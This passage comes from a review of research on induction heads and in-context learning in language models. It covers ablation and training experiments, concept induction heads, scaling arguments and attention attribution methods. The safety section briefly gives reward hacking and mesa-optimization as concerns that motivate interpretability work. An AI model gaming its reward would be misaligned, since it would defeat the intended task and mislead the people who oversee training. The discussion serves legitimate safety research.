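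However, if induction heads explain the loss measure but not few-shot learning, the thesis covers much less of what most people mean by in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues themselves used a task with labelled examples in Argument 4. The new ablations show that induction heads usually affect the token-loss difference more than function-vector heads do, but not that induction heads cause most of it in large models.

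The exclusion step may also understate induction's contribution. A function-vector score measures how much a head helps on few-shot prompts, so the step spares heads already known to be useful for the outcome. If some of those heads work partly by a loose form of induction, the experiment does not count that contribution. However, the score comes from an output averaged over prompts with many different answers. This average can carry information about the task but little about any particular answer, so a head that only copies answers should score low and stay among the heads to be removed.

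The experiment may also be biased in the other direction. Many of the function-vector heads that the researchers removed fall just outside the top 2% for induction, so removing them may also remove some induction. The experiment shows that large models can do these tasks without their more specialised induction heads as long as the best function-vector heads remain. It does not settle how the heads that score high on both measures work.

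Two other studies found that induction heads matter for few-shot performance, but how much depends on how the model was trained. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added copying exercises to the training text of models with up to 1 billion parameters and found no consistent few-shot gains for the same compute. Removing the top 2% of induction heads per layer hurt models trained only on natural text the most. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found that removing high-scoring induction heads hurt few-shot performance and late-token loss more in models that duplicate layers during training or run them repeatedly than in an ordinary model, though function-vector heads remained important.

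### Training a model without a reward for copying

Ablating induction heads in a trained model can't show whether the model needed them while it was learning. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) instead trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens and changed the loss for one. They left a token out of that model's loss whenever it and the token before it had already occurred as a pair in the same context. After one "Mrs Dursley", for example, the loss didn't include the prediction of "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". This removed 31.7% of tokens from the loss.

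The change greatly reduced copying. At step 5,000, the ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence correctly 93.7% of the time, and the altered model 13.3%. A model trained with the same number of tokens left out at random scored 93.5%, so the loss of training signal did not cause the drop. During training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads exceeded a prefix-matching score of 80%, compared with one in the altered model.

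The altered model could still learn from a few examples. The researchers tested both models on 34 tasks that normally call for an answer not found in the input, such as naming the capital of a new country. With five examples, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the altered one 19.5%. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples. When the researchers excluded examples with the same answer as the new case, the ordinary model fell to 15.1%, while the altered one reached 22.1%. Few-shot learning also emerged at similar times in both models, and the altered one still developed function-vector heads.

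This is good evidence against the idea that induction heads must form in their usual burst before a model can learn such tasks from examples. However, accuracy was low in both models. The main comparison also rests on one run of each, although two further seeds and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends. The altered model could still copy a little. A stricter version, which also left out pairs of merely similar tokens, did worse than the ordinary model on 17 of the 24 standard tests with a significant difference. But it excluded more than half of all tokens from the loss, so it may also have lost other useful training.

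Şahin and colleagues' results also suggest a possible explanation for the constant score. In the ordinary model, the token-loss difference jumped as usual, but in the altered models it got worse during training, even as they learned to do few-shot tasks. When the researchers recalculated the difference using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token, the ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared. If the usual measure mostly reflects repeated text, a two-layer model that copies well could plausibly score about as high as a model with 13 billion parameters.

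### Copying words instead of tokens

Suppressing exact copying doesn't show whether large models rely on the looser rule from the 2022 thesis, which matches things that are similar in meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words, including words that a model splits into several tokens, as it may split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output from a prompt where the word had appeared earlier and inserted it at the position just before "w" in a prompt where the word had not appeared earlier. If this raised the probability of "ax" one step later, the head was probably carrying the whole word. They called such heads concept induction heads, and used a similar test with random tokens to find token induction heads.

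Token induction heads attend to the next token to be copied, while concept induction heads tend to attend to the last token of the next word. In the four models the researchers studied, each with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, the top heads of each kind were mostly different. The researchers gave the models lists of ten words to copy, translate or replace with synonyms or antonyms, with 1,024 prompts per task. In Llama-2-7B, removing concept induction heads made the model worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but not at exact copying. Removing token induction heads made it worse at copying nonsense but not at translation. With 32 token induction heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated exactly. The results for Pythia were less clear.

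Concept induction heads also differ from function-vector heads, although the two scores are weakly correlated. Moving the outputs of concept induction heads from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt to a Japanese–Chinese one tended to make Llama-2-7B translate the Spanish word into Chinese. Moving the outputs of function-vector heads between translation prompts changed the output language but kept the meaning.

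These results support the view that something like induction operates on meaning, but they weaken Argument 4's link between that ability and exact copying. A head that works on whole words may do poorly on the 2022 paper's random-token test. The paper's translation head, which had a copying score of only 0.20, may have been closer to a concept induction head.

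## Can findings from small models be carried over to large ones?

In a two-layer attention-only model, researchers can see how an induction head works from the weights. Olsson and colleagues had no such method for large models, so their thesis depends on how far findings from small models apply to large ones. Some of them had already run into this problem in earlier work.

### From image models to language models

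Chris Olah, the paper's corresponding author, began this line of work on image models. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, argued that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in a neural network's weights by studying the connections between its neurons. The essay opened a series on circuits in the online journal Distill, which labelled the series early-stage exploratory research. Much of the series analyzed InceptionV1, an image classifier.

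The essay makes three claims: networks contain meaningful features, circuits connect these features, and the same features and circuits recur in different networks. Researchers call this recurrence universality. Without it, analyzing the inside of a small model would reveal little about any other model.

Language models have attention heads, which have no equivalent in InceptionV1, so researchers needed new methods. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues gave a near-complete account of attention-only models, which have no MLP layers, with one or two layers of attention. They recognised that this approach could hope to explain less than a third of a standard transformer, because MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters and many attention heads interact with them. The clearest way forward required finding neurons that each have a recognisable meaning, and the team had had limited success with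 this.

In-context Learning and Induction Heads gets around this obstacle with methods it compares to those used in neuroscience. Neuroscientists can learn about a part of the brain by watching it develop, studying patients with injuries to it, disturbing it in animals, or examining a few chosen neurons. The training snapshots correspond to watching development, the ablations to injuries, the smeared keys to disturbances, and the three heads in Argument 4 to the chosen neurons.

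Olsson and colleagues expected this kind of indirect evidence to become common in interpretability, and wanted to make it normal to report it even when it is inconclusive. They gave every argument a table rating its strength, which helps readers see how much they were claiming.

### The 34 models

The paper gives a total of 34 models but no count for each series. The last column below follows from its descriptions.

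| Series | Layers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention-only | 1 to 6 | 6 |
| Small, with MLP layers | 1 to 6 | 6 |
| Both small series again, trained only on books | 1 to 6 | 12 |
| Full-scale, with MLP layers | 4, 6, 10, 16, 24 and 40 | 6 |
| Smeared-key models, and ordinary ones for comparison | 1 and 2 | 4 |

The full-scale models, which Anthropic also used for other projects, range from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, so the paper's "large models" include some very small ones. The six-layer full-scale model has the same width and number of heads per layer as the six-layer small model with MLP layers, so the two series overlap in size. But the full-scale models were trained on an improved version of the data, and some of their heads can attend only to a fixed window of nearby tokens.

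### How strong is the evidence for each class of model?

The summary table by Olsson and colleagues gives the strongest rating that any of the six arguments earned:

| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
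| Contribute most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence is strongest for small attention-only models, weaker for small models with MLP layers, and weakest for large models. This is because ablation, the most direct test, is harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, and Olsson et al. did not run it on the large models.

For large models, the "medium" rating on the second claim comes entirely from Argument 1, the coincidence in timing, and the paper rates Argument 6 only as analogy. The paper's most ambitious claim therefore has the least direct support. Olsson and colleagues still considered the six arguments together a relatively strong case, though not conclusive.

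### Argument 6: the same curves at every size

In Argument 6, Olsson and colleagues use continuity to argue that findings from small models carry over to large ones. The phase change looks much the same in every model with more than one layer, whatever its size. None of their measurements show the mechanism changing somewhere between small and large models, so the simplest explanation is that it stays the same.

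Olsson et al. also cautioned that large models sometimes behave very differently from small ones. For example, the ability to do arithmetic can appear abruptly as models grow. The alternative they found most compelling is the shared-cause objection, that other useful combinations of heads form during the same phase change. Larger models have far more possible combinations. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has only 144 pairs of heads in different layers, while the 13-billion-parameter model, with 40 layers of 40 heads, has about 1.25 million. Above some size, such combinations could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

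The lack of a visible change is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the measurements could easily miss a change. They track loss on ordinary text and the matching of identical tokens. Neither would reveal the function-vector heads, which matter more for few-shot accuracy as models grow.

The paper's appendix reports differences between small and large models. In the small attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer. In the 24-layer and 40-layer models, most of them form in the first half, which leaves many layers to process their output. Models with more than 16 layers also begin to show a few heads that match prefixes but don't count as induction heads because they score negatively for copying.

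Even the small models include some exceptions. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that is not an induction head develops late in training, and removing it has an effect similar to reversing the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one induction head changes the token-loss difference in the opposite direction from usual. The team could not explain either case. These exceptions make it harder to assume that deeper models only repeat what the two-layer model does, though they don't refute Argument 6.

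### Induction heads in other models

A comment published with the paper shows that induction heads also appear in models not made by Anthropic. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the paper's definition to GPT-2 and to GPT-Neo, a family of open models. Olsson and colleagues report that he found potential induction heads in both, mostly from the middle layers onwards. He singled out one head in GPT2-XL and one in GPT-Neo-2.7B. In these heads, when the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* appeared twice, almost every token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed it in the first.

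This is good evidence that induction heads are widespread, but it does not show how much of in-context learning they account for. Lieberum's comment reports no ablations.

He also questioned the search for a minimum context length at which induction heads can form. He had found induction easy to learn on a synthetic dataset with a context of only four tokens, and he believed the minimum depends on how useful induction is for the data. This may explain why Aoyama and colleagues, working with different text, later found no induction heads with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

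### Safety, and the comparison with gradient descent

Olsson and colleagues hoped that reverse-engineering models would eventually help people judge the models' safety. Abrupt changes, or phase changes, make this harder because a dangerous ability could appear with little warning. Their example was reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward instead of doing the intended task. The formation of induction heads was a useful case to study because, as far as they knew, it was the first phase change in machine learning with a mechanistic explanation.

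Another concern was that a model's behaviour can shift with the context. Even if the context only brings out something the model had already learned, the resulting behaviour can be surprising and unwanted.

A remaining concern in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is mesa-optimization, in which a trained model runs an optimization process of its own. In-context learning would be an obvious place for this to happen. The paper reports that induction heads are the main mechanism for in-context learning, at least in small models, and that the team saw no evidence of mesa-optimizers. This offers limited reassurance about large models, because the paper describes no test designed to detect mesa-optimizers.

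In 2023 von Oswald and colleagues proposed a rival account, in which in-context learning resembles gradient descent. Suppose the context contains N example pairs of an input x_i and a number y_i, and a linear predictor starts with all its weights at zero. One step of gradient descent on half the mean squared error, with learning rate η, gives this prediction for a new input x:

prediction = (η/N) · Σ y_i (x_i · x)

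An attention head can compute the same sum if it omits softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights that sum to one. Its query is x, its keys are the x_i and its values are the y_i. The head in effect fits a predictor to the examples without changing any of the model's weights. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small transformers on regression problems and found that the trained models behaved much like gradient descent.

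The two accounts are similar because the formula, like an induction head, compares the new input with earlier ones and passes on what accompanied the best matches. An earlier head can bring each x_i and y_i together at one position, much as a previous-token head does, and von Oswald and colleagues suggested that induction might be a special case of their mechanism. They called their trained transformers mesa-optimizers, but only in the sense that the models fit a predictor to the context, not that they pursue goals of their own.

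Their account has the same problem as Argument 6. The formula proves that attention can perform a step of gradient descent, and the experiments show that small transformers can learn to do something similar on regression problems. Neither shows that large language models learn from ordinary text in this way.

### Why does a head attend where it does?

After 2022, Anthropic's researchers returned to the MLP layers. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. In 2022 the team had used toy models to study one possible explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. In 2023 and 2024 the team developed dictionary learning to try to recover those features. This method trains a second network to describe the first network's activity as a combination of a few features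 from a large learned set. By mid-2024 it worked on models with billions of parameters, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues 2026).

In 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model influence one another to produce a particular output. To build one, researchers replace the MLP layers with a more interpretable substitute and hold the model's attention patterns fixed. Fixing the attention patterns keeps the calculation simple, but the graph then cannot show why a head attends where it does.

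Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, completes "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" if the text has already mentioned Aunt Sally. The original attribution graph showed that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word, which is the main thing to explain about induction. Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., July 2025) returned to the example and added this explanation.

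Their method uses the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is a product of the query position's vector, a matrix W and the key position's vector. If each vector is a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_i · W f_j) + remaining terms

Here a_i is the strength of feature f_i at the query position, b_j is the strength of feature f_j at the key position, and the remaining terms cover biases and anything the features don't capture. Sorting the pairs by size shows which features contributed most to the head's attention.

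In the Aunt Sally example, the circuit resembles the two-step circuit from 2021, but with more abstract features. At the first "Sally", some heads look for a title that comes before a name, and record that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", later heads look both for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers prevented the later heads from matching on the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally".

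To get this effect, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", others take over. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads. If large models often compensate like this, removing one head at a time could greatly understate how much induction contributes.

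When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text ends with "Aunt Mary", two kinds of match contribute separately. One links "Mary" to the token that followed it earlier, as in exact induction, and the other links features for names of aunts and uncles. A commercial model can therefore use exact and looser matching at the same time, though these are only individual examples. The method also explains just one attention score at a time, and it cannot automatically identify why a head did not attend to the other positions.

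### Looser induction, and the limits of studying heads

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al. 2026) found further support for looser induction in the same model. Heads in early layers often copy literally, while some in the middle layers match words across languages, or match "aunt" with "uncle". One head matches words by rhyme. In a poem with a line ending in "dream", it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because the two words share a vowel sound. It then promotes another line break.

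This head is loose only in where it attends, and it copies the attended token exactly. This matches only half of the looser rule in the 2022 thesis, which also allows the output to differ from the attended token, as it must in translation. Luger and colleagues also note that their induction score, which counts only matches between identical tokens, does not track this looser behaviour. Ablation studies that choose heads with a similar score may therefore leave many looser induction heads in place.

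A more basic difficulty is that an attention head may not be the right unit to count. In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary notes from 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues described a model of attention whose features could draw on several heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they typically needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They took this as evidence that some attention features are spread over several heads. A year later, Luger and colleagues still suspected this but knew of no confirmed example in a real language model.

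In another experiment, Jermyn and colleagues tried to reconstruct attention patterns from pairs of query and key features. About 1,000 induction features, including some that matched surnames or words for directions, accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. This may be weaker support for the 2022 thesis than it seems, because the researchers struggled to reproduce the model's real attention patterns accurately with a reasonable number of features. Induction may dominate only the part of those patterns that the method could capture.

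A single head can also do several unrelated things. Luger and colleagues found one that links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, joins the pieces of long words, and helps measure the width of a line. They had already identified its role in handling years when a further test showed that it attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

Researchers can break MLP layers into interpretable features, but they still have no equivalent method for attention layers. Luger and colleagues name several obstacles: a head can serve several functions, a feature may be spread over several heads, and some features may be too complex to describe simply even once isolated. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a 2026 conference paper, also describes a lack of tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token, and proposes a method for splitting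 queries and keys into simpler parts. Barez and colleagues still list extending attribution-graph methods to attention patterns as an open question.
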